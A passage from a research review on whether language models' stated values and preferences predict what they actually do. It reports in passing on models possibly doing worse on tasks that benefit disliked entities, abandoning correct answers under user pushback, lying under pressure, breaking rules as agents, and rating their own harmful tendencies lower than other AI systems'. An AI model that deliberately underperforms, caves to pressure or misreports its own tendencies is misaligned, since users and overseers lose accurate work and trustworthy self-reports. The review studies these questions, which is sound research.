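Task performance was much less sensitive to preference. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and each correct answer would help a user win money for one of the entities. Accuracy rose with preference in two models (correlations of 0.55 and 0.64) and showed no relationship with it in two others. In the fifth, accuracy fell slightly as preference rose, and the fall was statistically significant on only one of two sets of questions. Even where the correlation was 0.64, accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.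 The correlation is high because this small rise was fairly steady.

Slama and colleagues found no effect on harder tasks, where the model used tools to find information or solve security puzzles, but they warn that the test was too small to detect a slight one. It used 53 information tasks and 16 puzzles, with five entities on each side and five runs for each entity. If success rates were near half and the runs were independent, it could reliably detect only gaps of at least about five percentage points on the information tasks and ten on the puzzles. An effect as small as the one on the reading questions would have gone unnoticed.

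Zhou and Ackerman's preliminary work suggests another reason to expect small effects on tests with right answers. Before choosing writing tasks, they tried strongly urging effort on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, and scores did not improve. If urging a model to try harder doesn't raise its score, a donation to its favourite cause is unlikely to. A dislike could still lower the score, since a model can always do worse.

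In an older experiment that also used donations, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024, *Stick to your Role!*) had models play characters from Tolkien's Middle-earth. Each character filled in the PVQ and decided how many of ten coins to give a beggar. In the more stable models, characters who valued benevolence and universalism tended to give more and those who valued power and achievement tended to give less, but the correlations were below 0.3.

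Much of that weakness came from the characters' instability. Kovač and colleagues had each model chat about an unrelated topic first, such as chess or grammar, and the topic alone changed which characters scored higher. Even in the most stable model, Mixtral, the characters' rankings correlated across topics at only 0.43 for values and 0.31 for donations. If we treat these figures as reliabilities, the correlation between values and donations could be expected to reach only about √(0.43 × 0.31), or 0.37. The result is better evidence of how poorly 2024 models stayed in character than of whether a model's own values guide what it does.

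Games test survey answers against choices with clearer stakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used those preferences to predict play in the final round of several games, where no later moves could complicate the choice. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. Errors about the partner's payoff and the effect on the environment varied with the game and the model.

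### Can a model forecast its own behaviour?

People often read a survey answer as a forecast. They expect a model that puts honesty above kindness to usually act honestly when the two conflict. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, including discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. They measured how often each model showed the tested behaviour under different conditions, and the model predicted its own rates. The sycophancy test, for example, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each school or university subject. The study had 12 entries: six smaller models, and three leading models each tested with and without reasoning.

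| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's actual rates |
| --- | --- |
| The model, asked how often it would act this way | 0.04 |
| The model, asked how often it would put value A above value B | 0.09 |
| The model, asked about AI systems in general | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI in general and shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
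| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

The second row comes closest to a trade-off survey, and its result is barely better than the first row's. For tendencies where a high rate would be harmful, models also predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI systems in general. Leading models were no better than smaller ones at identifying which tendencies were their own.

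Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of AI assistants rather than knowledge of themselves. The comparison with other models' answers supports this well. If a model had special access to its own tendencies, its answers should fit its own behaviour clearly better than they fit other models' behaviour, but the advantage was only 0.02.

The low correlations are limited evidence against value surveys. They measure how well a model predicts when it will act a certain way more or less often, for instance whether it will give in more readily about philosophy than about physics. A model could put honesty first and still predict these differences poorly. Some models also predicted a rate of zero in every condition, which Blandfort and Pawar scored as a correlation of zero. Those predictions are badly wrong about how often the models give in, but they aren't evidence about how the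 models rank their values.

Their controls would still be useful in survey research. If one model's survey answers predict another model's behaviour just as well as its own, the survey has measured something the models share. Researchers could check this with Slama and colleagues' data by using each model's ranking of the entities to predict the other models' refusals.

A similar problem arises when language models judge the behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of samples of their writing. For one trait close to helpfulness, the descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same samples. Using only the model judges would have made the questionnaire look quite valid.

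### The factor a model names and the factor that moves it

A model's stated priorities can differ from the ones its choices imply. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option scored low, medium or high on four factors, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model picked an option and named the factor that mattered most. These choices are hypothetical too, but they allow a direct comparison between the stated priority and the one implied by many decisions.

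For each model, Freedman and Toni fitted a weight β to each factor:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + sum of (β × d) over the four factors

Here d is the number of levels by which A beats B on a factor, from −2 to 2, and β₀ accounts for any general tendency to pick A. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5. Drug A has high efficacy and low safety, drug B has the reverse, and they tie on everything else. If β₀ is zero, the log-odds of choosing A are 4 − 3 = 1, so the model should choose A 73 per cent of the time, with efficacy as the driving factor.

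The fitted weights correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems, but the factor a model named matched the driving factor only 61.0 per cent of the time. Even that figure overstates how well the models identified the driving factor, because usually only one or two of the four factors favour the chosen option. By a rough calculation, a model that named one of those at random would match about half the time.

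Some of the mismatches are harmless, because naming the second factor is hardly a mistake when two factors contributed almost equally. Disagreement was 42 per cent in the closest quarter of cases and 11 per cent in the clearest quarter. The models also weren't naming factors blindly, since they almost never named an irrelevant factor, such as the symmetry of the packaging, when the researchers substituted it for durability.

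The best evidence comes from Freedman and Toni, who took 314 cases in which the factor a model named differed from the factor that drove its choice, and deleted one or the other from the description. Deleting the driving factor changed the choice 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the named factor. To predict whether honesty or kindness will decide a model's next reply, a researcher may therefore learn more by varying how much of each is at stake across many cases than by asking the model which matters more.
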